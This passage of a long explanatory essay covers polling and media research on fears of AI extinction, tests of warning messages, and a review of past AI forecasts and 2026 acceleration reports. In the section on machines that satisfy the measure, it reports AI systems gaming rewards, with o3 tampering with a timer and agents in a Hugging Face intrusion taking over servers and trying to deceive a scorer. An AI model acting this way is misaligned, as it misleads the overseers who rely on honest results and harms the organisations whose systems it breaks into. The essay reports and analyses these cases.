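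*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) draws on 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, coverage rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent in it, and writers linked AI more closely with danger. The pause letter also appeared in the second six months, so we can't tell how much of the change came from ChatGPT and how much from the warnings.

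Even then, most articles about AI's harms were not about extinction. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to find 12,385 articles that reported harm from AI, published in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the American articles, 37 percent covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31 percent covered deliberate misuse, and 20 percent covered unsafe or failing systems, though an article could fall into more than one category. The last category includes both machine takeovers and ordinary malfunctions, so extinction probably featured in well under a fifth of the articles. The researchers could download only 17.5 percent of the links, partly because of paywalls, so the results may not hold for newspapers that charge readers.

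Allaham and colleagues also compared American outlets by political leaning. On unsafe systems, outlets on the right wrote about AI annihilating humankind, while outlets on the left wrote about chatbots whose safeguards break easily. Both sides covered discrimination heavily, but the right reported on chatbots biased against conservatives, and the left reported on the arrest of a pregnant woman after a faulty face match. Readers who agree that the news is full of "AI bias" may therefore have read about different victims. These are only examples, however, and the right-wing outlets supplied only about 460 articles.

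Reporters have relied on a small circle of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Brennen and others of thirty years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the space given to AI experts. Only 6 percent of the experts were women, and journalists favoured people from industry over academics. Academics are more prominent when they write the articles themselves. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) found 74 Swedish newspaper opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics wrote 31 of them, company staff 15 and politicians 14. From 2022 onwards these pieces put more emphasis on short-term risks, which is not what we would expect if talk of extinction had been crowding those risks out.

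In the newest of these studies, Anthis and colleagues found that one of the main arguments in newspapers and on Twitter was whether to slow down or speed up AI development. By September 2026, pollsters were asking the public the same question.

### How worried are people?

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 38 percent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and 35 percent were somewhat concerned. The headline figure of 73 percent combines the two groups.

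For Politico's poll, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 adults online how large they thought the risk was, from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. The share of Americans who fear extinction is 17, 37 or 63 percent, depending on which of these answers one counts. These figures are compatible with Quinnipiac's, because someone who puts the risk at one in a hundred may still be very concerned about it.

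People worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52 percent said they were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent said autonomous AI agents. A CBS/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found the same order of concern. Most Americans who fear AI seem to have in mind something closer to the attackers Bill Joy warned about than to the machines Butler thought would succeed humans.

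Experts and the public rank the dangers in much the same way. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports how 400 registered voters and about 120 machine-learning researchers judged 18 risks. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but would be more damaging if they happened. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging than researchers did, and more of them wanted development to slow down. Only about 1.5 percent of the 8,000 researchers invited took part, so those who did may not be typical.

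In 2023 pollsters asked people whether they agreed with the exact words of the extinction statement, including its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research group Rethink Priorities reports a survey in which 59 percent of Americans agreed and 26 percent disagreed. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, 70 percent agreed. A year later, only about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed, according to Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The wording was the same each time, so the differences must come from something else, such as who answered and when.

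The 2026 questions were different, so we can't treat the difference between 59 and 73 as a rise. The closest comparison is on harm in general. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, 48 percent of respondents leaned towards thinking that AI would do more good than harm, and 31 percent thought the opposite. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 34 percent expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 53 percent expected more harm than good. The pollsters and the wording differ here too, but a reversal this large probably reflects a real change in opinion.

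### How the question moves the answer

The 2026 polls all covered the pace of AI development but offered different choices. Reuters/Ipsos asked 1,277 adults whether slowing down would be good or bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). AP-NORC asked only about the current pace (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

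| Poll | Reported by | Choice | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | Blaze Media | Pause development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS/YouGov, 16–18 September | CBS News | Included slowing down and stopping completely | Very few for stopping; slowing preferred |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to 20 September | The Straits Times | Slowing down is good, or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
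| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | Four options, including stopping until safety can be evaluated and slowing down | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, autumn | Los Angeles Times | Too fast, about right, too slow | 64%, 27%, 8% |

Support for a halt was 48 percent in Politico's poll, where the main alternative was carrying on, and 30 percent in a poll where people could choose to slow down instead. Some of Politico's respondents presumably wanted a slowdown and picked the closest answer. People were not randomly assigned to the two questions, so other differences between the polls may explain part of the gap. Agreement was highest when slowing down was presented as a side effect. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

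Questions about competition show the same problem. When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important for the US to stay ahead. But in the CBS/YouGov survey taken the same week, most people said America must develop AI faster than China. Senators who want a pause or a race can each quote a poll honestly without telling voters what happens to their preferred policy when the two conflict.

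Republicans and Democrats differ more about the remedy than about the danger. In Politico's poll, 17 percent on each side thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, but 58 percent on the left wanted a pause, compared with 44 percent on the right.

### Did the September warnings raise concern?

Reuters/Ipsos found in September that 39 percent of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August. The Straits Times gives only the September sample size, 1,277, and the August sample is assumed here to be the same size.

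1. The expected random error in each poll depends on its share and its size. For August it is the square root of 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277, or 1.34 points. For September it is the square root of 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277, or 1.36 points.
2. The error in the difference combines the two. The square root of 1.34² + 1.36² is about 1.9 points.
3. The usual 95 percent range is 1.96 times this on either side, or about 3.8 points.
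4. The change therefore lies somewhere between a fall of 0.8 points and a rise of 6.8.

A three-point rise is too small to distinguish from no change with samples of this size. If opinion had stayed the same, about 12 percent of such pairs of polls would show a gap of at least three points in either direction. Each poll would need roughly 2,000 people for a three-point gap to just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and somewhat more in practice because weighting the samples adds error. The September figure was also the highest since pollsters began asking the question in March, which is slightly better evidence of a trend, though one poll in any series has to be the highest.

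In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of people who expect more harm than good from AI had hardly changed since March, despite the break-in at Hugging Face and the warnings that followed. Lack of awareness doesn't fully explain this, since 69 percent of those in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. Perhaps the warnings mostly confirmed what people already thought. They may also have raised fear of extinction in particular, which neither of these questions measures.

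### From concern to priority and action

Polls mostly measure how worried people are about AI. Someone can be very worried about it but still rank it below the price of food, and never write to a politician about either.

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said this about protecting workers, and most said it about the environment and economic growth, so the question doesn't show what they would give up. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation. The ranking may have changed since the events of 2026.

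Competing priorities were also the main reason people gave for rejecting the extinction statement. Rethink Priorities asked a new sample to explain their answers and sorted the replies of those who disagreed:

- 36 percent said other problems mattered more, often climate change.
- 23 percent did not believe AI would cause extinction.
- 22 percent said AI was not a threat yet. One recalled writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, "and here we are 39 years later".
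- 9 percent said people would stay in control, often because a machine does only what someone has programmed it to do. Wiener was already attacking this reassurance in 1960.

Many objected specifically to the comparison with nuclear war and pandemics. The comparison probably helped get the statement into the news, but without it some of these people might have supported action on AI.

There is less evidence about how people act. Trippenbach and colleagues found almost no Google search interest in "AI regulation" after the pause letter, the extinction statement or the Bletchley summit. Searches rose in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. A search is only weak evidence of political interest, though it takes slightly more effort than answering a pollster. Worried voters may also not know which party to turn to, since about four in ten Americans trust neither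 on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### Which messages work?

Trippenbach and colleagues tried to find out what would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw a typical message three or four times. Because they had to choose, people couldn't give every message a high score.

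Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and inequality and mental health did poorly. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

The ranking can help a campaigner choose a single advertisement, but it doesn't show that warnings about extinction fail. The least compelling of six themes may still work better than no message, and the test had no group that saw none. Only three messages represented each theme, and mental health scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. The test also didn't measure whether people actually signed a petition. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom connected this with politics, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. The winning theme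 may therefore produce less action than its score suggests.

An experiment with 1,200 Americans did include a control group, and its results are more favorable to warnings about catastrophe. Some participants received a fearful appeal about existential and catastrophic risk from AI, others a hopeful one, and others a mixture. All three raised the perceived risk, and the fearful appeal raised it most. The fearful appeal also had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. But the hopeful appeal increased support for regulation most, partly because it made people think regulation would work. Both fear and hope made people more inclined to look for information and discuss the subject.

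The third test used an evening talk and discussion instead of a few sentences. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute, spoke at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then answered counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and audience questions for another 13. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

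| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The median answer rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent, but people chose from seven broad ranges, and 54 of the 89 chose the same range both times. The average rose by only 6 points. Agreement with the extinction statement was already 93 percent at the start and rose to 96 percent.

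These people chose to spend an evening on a book with that title, so they don't represent the public. There was no comparison group, some people may have given higher answers to be polite, and nobody asked them again a month later. The change in the expert row comes from only two people. The newcomers' shift is more convincing, since nine of the 15 moved up and none moved down. It suggests that an hour of argument can persuade someone who is curious and new to the subject. Before the talk, however, people who knew more about the arguments were no more worried than people who knew less, which is some evidence against the idea that sceptics just haven't heard the arguments.

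### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Very few experiments help with this question, and the closest one is about AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups each read a short text on the topic, which was either positive or negative and came from either a scientist or a news outlet. The fifth read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

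| Message | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI wastes energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The figures show the change compared with people who read nothing. The content of the text made a large difference, but the messenger made almost none. The messenger clearly affected only one of many outcomes, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and that effect may be due to chance, since testing many outcomes often produces a false positive. Brodeur and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment on home heating by Hafner and others, which used four types of messenger.

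Messengers may still matter in the debate about extinction. A scientist and a journalist reporting on scientists are both fairly ordinary sources, and neither gains much from what people believe about energy use. The dispute about AI warnings concerns people like Amodei, who sells the product, and Coxon, who gave up shares to criticise it. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same warning and attributing it to a chief executive, a former employee, an independent scientist or a campaigner, depending on the group.

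Without such a test, the evidence is mostly indirect. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites Neri and Cozman's argument that public awareness of existential risk has come more from experts' statements than from actual incidents. They made that argument in 2019, long before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also concerns awareness, and people can be aware of a warning without believing it.

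The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74 percent of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. That distrust might lead people to dismiss Amodei's warnings as marketing, or to believe them because they sound like a confession.

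## Have events shown who was right, and why does the argument return?

A reader who trusts neither Amodei nor his critics can compare each side's predictions with what happened. Many of the predictions now have clear outcomes, but hardly any of those are about the disaster itself.

### Dates that passed and limits that fell

People who expected very powerful machines have mostly erred by predicting when they would arrive, while sceptics have mostly erred by claiming that a machine would never do some particular thing. The table introduces Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and an enthusiast for it, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised neural networks.

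| Who and when | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Within twenty years, machines would be able to do any work a man can do | Nothing close to this existed in 1985 |
| Good, 1965 | Someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Nobody did |
| Vinge, 1993 | People would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years | The thirty years ended in 2023 without it |
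| Singularity Institute, about 2001 | Its own AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | The institute never built one |
| Brown and Duguid, 2000 | Robots lack the social life through which people learn to speak and reason | Language models learned to converse from text |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table | OpenAI's models answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
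| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning was "hitting a wall" | GPT-4 was far more capable a year later |

Only Vinge has even a partial defence, because he also wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The forecasters' record is a good reason to distrust anybody's date, including those predicted in 2026. It is weaker evidence about the danger, since a person can be right about how a machine would behave and wrong by decades about when engineers will build it.

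LeCun was wrong about more than timing. He had argued that no program could learn such obvious facts by reading, because nobody bothers to write them down. Marcus can reply that his complaint was about reliability, which is still a problem. Some of OpenAI's own researchers say their agents produce "AI slop" that needs close checking, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

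Each side likes to quote the other's most embarrassing predictions, so a list like this can't show which side is wrong more often.

### Machines that satisfy the measure

Events have supported Wiener's 1960 warning, that a machine may pursue the purpose we gave it instead of the one we meant, more than any other. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to finish the race. Instead, the program drove in circles in a lagoon where it could hit the same targets again and again. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, but it still scored about 20 percent more than human players.

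METR found much more capable systems doing the same kind of thing. In June 2025 it reported that o3, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, had cheated in 30 percent of its attempts at one set of research tasks. When asked to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the timer. When METR asked afterwards whether its approach matched what the user intended, o3 answered no all ten times. On a larger set of software tasks it cheated in fewer than 1 percent of attempts, perhaps because it usually couldn't see the scoring code. METR's investigators later found that hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 had worked on ways to deceive a scorer that probably did not exist.

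Ben Garfinkel hoped that developers would notice bad behaviour in weak systems and correct it before building strong ones. They noticed it early, as he expected, but ten years after the boat example they still hadn't eliminated it, and the systems had become more deceptive.

The agents at Hugging Face took over servers as a step towards a passing grade, which is the sort of thing Omohundro's chess robot would do. It doesn't follow that AI systems have power as their goal.

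### Two warnings about misuse

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story for several paragraphs. It published only a small version, citing "concerns about malicious applications" such as fake news and spam. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

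OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 looks mistaken. The delay doesn't explain much of the lack of harm, because anyone could download the copy from August. The broader worry about misuse was better founded. Since 2024 OpenAI has published reports on propagandists and fraudsters who used ChatGPT. Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a company withholds a model. That is a fair criticism of the companies' judgement, although OpenAI was right about what people would do with such a model and wrong only about which model would matter.

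Researchers have more directly tested the claim that AI would help amateurs make biological weapons. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to work with leading AI models or with the internet alone. Over eight weeks they attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. In results published in 2026, 5.2 percent of the AI group and 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

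Those percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, and a combined estimate put its success rate on a typical task at between 0.74 and 2.62 times that of the other group. The trial therefore counts against the idea that the chatbots of 2025 had made amateurs into competent virologists, but it can't rule out that they doubled an amateur's chance of succeeding at a typical task. It also doesn't show what models released more than a year later can do.

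### Is an intelligence explosion beginning?

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI systems to speed up the building of better ones. Researchers can now measure whether this is happening, and they tried to in two reports in November 2026.

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had spent eleven weeks with the company's data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team relied heavily on an index that combines many benchmark tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. After allowing for what the index might miss, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier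 rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

The figure depends on some debatable choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Unreleased Anthropic models raised the estimate. Anthropic had reported 1.7 in a document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae explains that METR's number is higher because METR included newer models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

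METR guessed that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. We can turn this into an estimate of how much AI helps:

1. Call Anthropic's old pace 1. Its new pace is 2, so the increase is 1.
2. AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and other causes for 0.2.
3. Without AI, the pace would therefore be 1.2.
4. AI multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

The same calculation gives a multiplier of about 1.2 if the true acceleration is only 1.3, and about 2.1 if it is 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

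Even if AI alone doubled a company's pace, that would not amount to an explosion, because the company might speed up once and then continue at the new pace. A similar speed-up has happened before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to "reasoning" models. Its later analysis found that the score has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. A new training method may therefore nearly double the pace without starting a runaway process.

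Outsiders would need to know whether each gain is harder to find than the last to tell a single speed-up from the start of an explosion. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress within twelve months, but it was not confident, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times. It also reported that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training without people. Anthropic removed the details of the obstacles, the forecasts and the estimates of algorithmic progress from the public version, so outsiders cannot examine the evidence that matters most for Good's argument.

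Anthropic's public account had been less alarming. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR concluded that the public document "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

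METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR had accepted that the risk from an earlier model was low, partly because nobody had publicly reported that model automating any key area of research.

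The speed-up surprised people who take the danger seriously, so sceptics were not alone if they failed to predict it. According to TheZvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the report on the Hugging Face intrusion, had expected AI to speed research up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Staff members' own estimates don't settle how much AI helps them. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, some developers were reluctant to do the tasks that had to be done without AI, and one completed none of them (METR 2026). This reluctance made the comparison less reliable, and METR called its new estimate "likely a bad proxy" for the real effect.

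### OpenAI's smaller number

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, reports a more modest result. In October, the company estimates, its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI warned that the models may have improved by less than this, because researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

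OpenAI's overall progress had sped up much less than its agents' success rates. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. That is 17 percent faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch measured. Each researcher was running 11 times as much agent work as in May, but TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more activity doesn't establish faster scientific progress.

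OpenAI's researchers also described where the ideas behind their models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released with the report, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. OpenAI aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would require much more than this kind of help.

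The 17 percent increase and the doubling can both be true because METR and OpenAI made different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic with Anthropic's past, while OpenAI compared itself with the industry trend. If Anthropic was partly catching up, its own pace could double while the industry's best models improved only slightly faster than before. The figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this reading. METR offered another explanation, that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

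In late November, OpenAI published figures on how well its models, before any later training, predict text they have not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi describes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a huge leap to GPT-6.2. He takes this as further evidence of acceleration. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test with.

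### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is easier to check than most warnings because Kokotajlo and his four co-authors described events month by month. In their scenario, AI systems take over programming at a leading American company in early 2027, then research, and become superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, the AI systems later kill everyone.

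The forecasters graded their own predictions for 2025, perhaps generously. They found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the other predictions were on track. At that rate, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, and superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029.

During 2025 they came to expect slower progress, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for when an AI could replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is reasonable to revise a forecast when evidence arrives, but a shift of more than a year within a few months shows that the date was never very precise.

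The November reports gave both sides new material for their arguments. In the scenario, AI doubles the speed of the fictional company's algorithmic research around the turn of 2027. TheZvi argues that a doubling in October 2026 puts Anthropic several months ahead of that. The comparison is rough because algorithmic research is only one source of the progress that METR measured.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's figures and similar ones from Google to reach the opposite conclusion. He looked at the longest tasks that AI can complete 80 percent of the time. The scenario implied tasks 111 times as long as OpenAI's agents managed in real work, and 114 times as long as agents managed at Google. Forecasts that extrapolate from METR's tests were too high by factors of 33 and 41. Naam adds that the gap is growing.

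Both could be right. Benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and an automatic score, which real research usually lacks, so a model may do far better on tests than at work. Naam's figures are strong evidence that AI can't yet replace a researcher for weeks at a time. But METR heard that the speed-up at Anthropic came mainly from AI assisting people, and AI that needs frequent help can still save them a lot of time. Naam's objection is much more serious for the scenario, which depends on AI eventually working alone.

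### Why a full scorecard would not end the dispute

Most warnings about AI are conditional. Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. If they slowed down and nothing terrible happened, his forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition was never met.

Successful precautions can also make a warning seem unfounded. Before 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that stored years as two digits, and very little went wrong on New Year's Day. The repairs may have worked, or people may have exaggerated the danger. Some countries had done little and also had few problems, which provided a partial check on whether the repairs were needed. Nobody will be able to compare a world that took precautions against superintelligence with one that didn't.

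Extinction forecasts are a special case because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one. Every such forecast that people have been able to check has therefore failed, whether the forecasters were foolish or were right about a real risk that happened not to strike. If a pessimist puts the risk at 2 percent a year and an optimist puts it at 0.01 percent, the chance of surviving ten years is about 82 percent (0.98^10) on the pessimist's estimate and 99.9 percent on the optimist's. For someone who initially thought each equally likely to be right, ten years of survival should lower the probability that the pessimist is right only from 50 percent to about 45 percent. The same ten years would be strong evidence against a forecast of near-certain extinction within five years.

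None of this excuses making warnings that no event could prove wrong. People who warn about AI can say what they expect to see along the way, and by when. Amodei gave 6 to 12 months for his worry about agents taking over the internet, so outsiders should be able to judge it by September 2027, whatever they think of his motives.

Waiting for better evidence can make a technology harder to change, as David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, customers and laws have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, fits AI well. In 1960 Wiener could have persuaded a few dozen laboratories to work differently, but his only evidence was a checkers program.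 In 2026 there were transcripts of agents attacking a real company, but by then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, rather than banning new technologies or giving up. By this standard, a 90-day suspension of a model is better than publishing its weights, since officials can lift a suspension but nobody can recall the weights. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for resilience is similar. The advice works less well for the worst case, an uncontrollable superintelligence, because it relies on learning from mistakes and people might not be able to recover from the first one.

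### Why the argument keeps coming back

Attention to warnings about AI rose in 2014–15, 2023 and 2026, and Joy's essay produced a smaller burst in 2000. The same argument is available each time because nobody has solved the problem. No researcher since Wiener has shown how to be sure of a very capable machine's purpose, and in 2026 Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for a superintelligence. But the problem was equally unsolved in 2005 and 2018, when few newspapers covered it, so something else must explain the timing.

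Inherited stories have the same problem as an explanation. The disobedient broom, Butler's evolving machines and the *Terminator* films were always available, and they probably affect what people imagine when they hear a warning. But if these stories were enough to explain the waves of warnings, any impressive machine should set one off. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, and OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, but neither produced warnings on the scale of 2015 or 2023.

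In a 1972 essay about pollution, the American economist Anthony Downs proposed a theory of how public attention to a problem rises and falls, which he called the *issue-attention cycle*. Experts know about the problem before the public cares. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who enthusiastically expect a quick solution. As they gradually learn how much a solution would cost, often to themselves, they become discouraged or bored, and a newer issue draws their attention. Public interest in the problem then stays low for a long time, but the organisations founded during the alarm survive, and the issue may briefly regain attention.

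For each wave, Downs's cycle can be compared with the other two explanations, jumps in capability and the interests of the people who warn.

| | 2000 | 2014–15 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in capability | None that year; IBM's chess computer had beaten the world champion in 1997 | Programs that recognise images and speech | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Agents that break into companies and speed up AI research |
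| Interests behind the warning | Hard to find; Joy asked his own industry to give up research | Small; new institutes needed donors | Large; heads of AI companies signed | Larger still; Anthropic was about to sell shares |
| What came after | Attention faded, with little new policy | Attention faded; grants and institutes remained | Summits, then the turn away from safety in Paris | Too early to tell |

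Jumps in capability match the last three waves well. They don't explain the wave in 2000, when Joy relied mainly on forecasts of future computing power, or the quiet after AlphaGo and GPT-3. Perhaps a jump starts a wave only when ordinary people can see what it means for them. Millions of people could talk to ChatGPT, whereas GPT-3 was at first available mainly to programmers. Each wave also had a widely read text by a prominent person or group, from Joy's article to Amodei's essay, so a wave may also depend on someone being ready to interpret the jump.

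Commercial interests explain why recent warnings got so much attention better than they explain why people made them. An AI company can get much wider press coverage for a warning than Bostrom could. But neither Wiener in 1960 nor Joy had anything obvious to gain, and the companies also had commercial reasons to seek attention in years when there were few warnings. The commercial explanation would be more convincing if warnings had increased when companies needed money rather than when their models became more capable. Both happened in 2026, so that year can't help distinguish between the two explanations.

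Downs's cycle partly fits the decline after 2023. Governments promised to set thresholds for severe risk, learned how much companies disliked rules, and turned to other issues. Public opinion fits less well. Americans polled in 2026 were more pessimistic about AI than those polled in 2023, so politicians seem to have lost interest before voters did. The theory is most useful for explaining how one wave of concern prepares the next, through institutions that outlast it. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, wrote the pause letter of 2023, and the British institute set up that year was still testing models in 2026.

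The best account combines two of these explanations. Visible jumps in capability largely determine when people become alarmed, and each jump revives the old argument because the control problem is still unsolved. This account leaves the 2000 wave mostly unexplained, though that was also the weakest wave. If researchers found a convincing way to control very capable systems and the next jump still caused the same alarm, inherited stories would look much more important than they do now.

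As of November 2026, the latest wave had not yet faced Downs's test of whether public concern lasts once people have to make sacrifices. Large majorities told pollsters they wanted companies to meet safety standards even if this slowed development, but few of them had yet had to give anything up for it.
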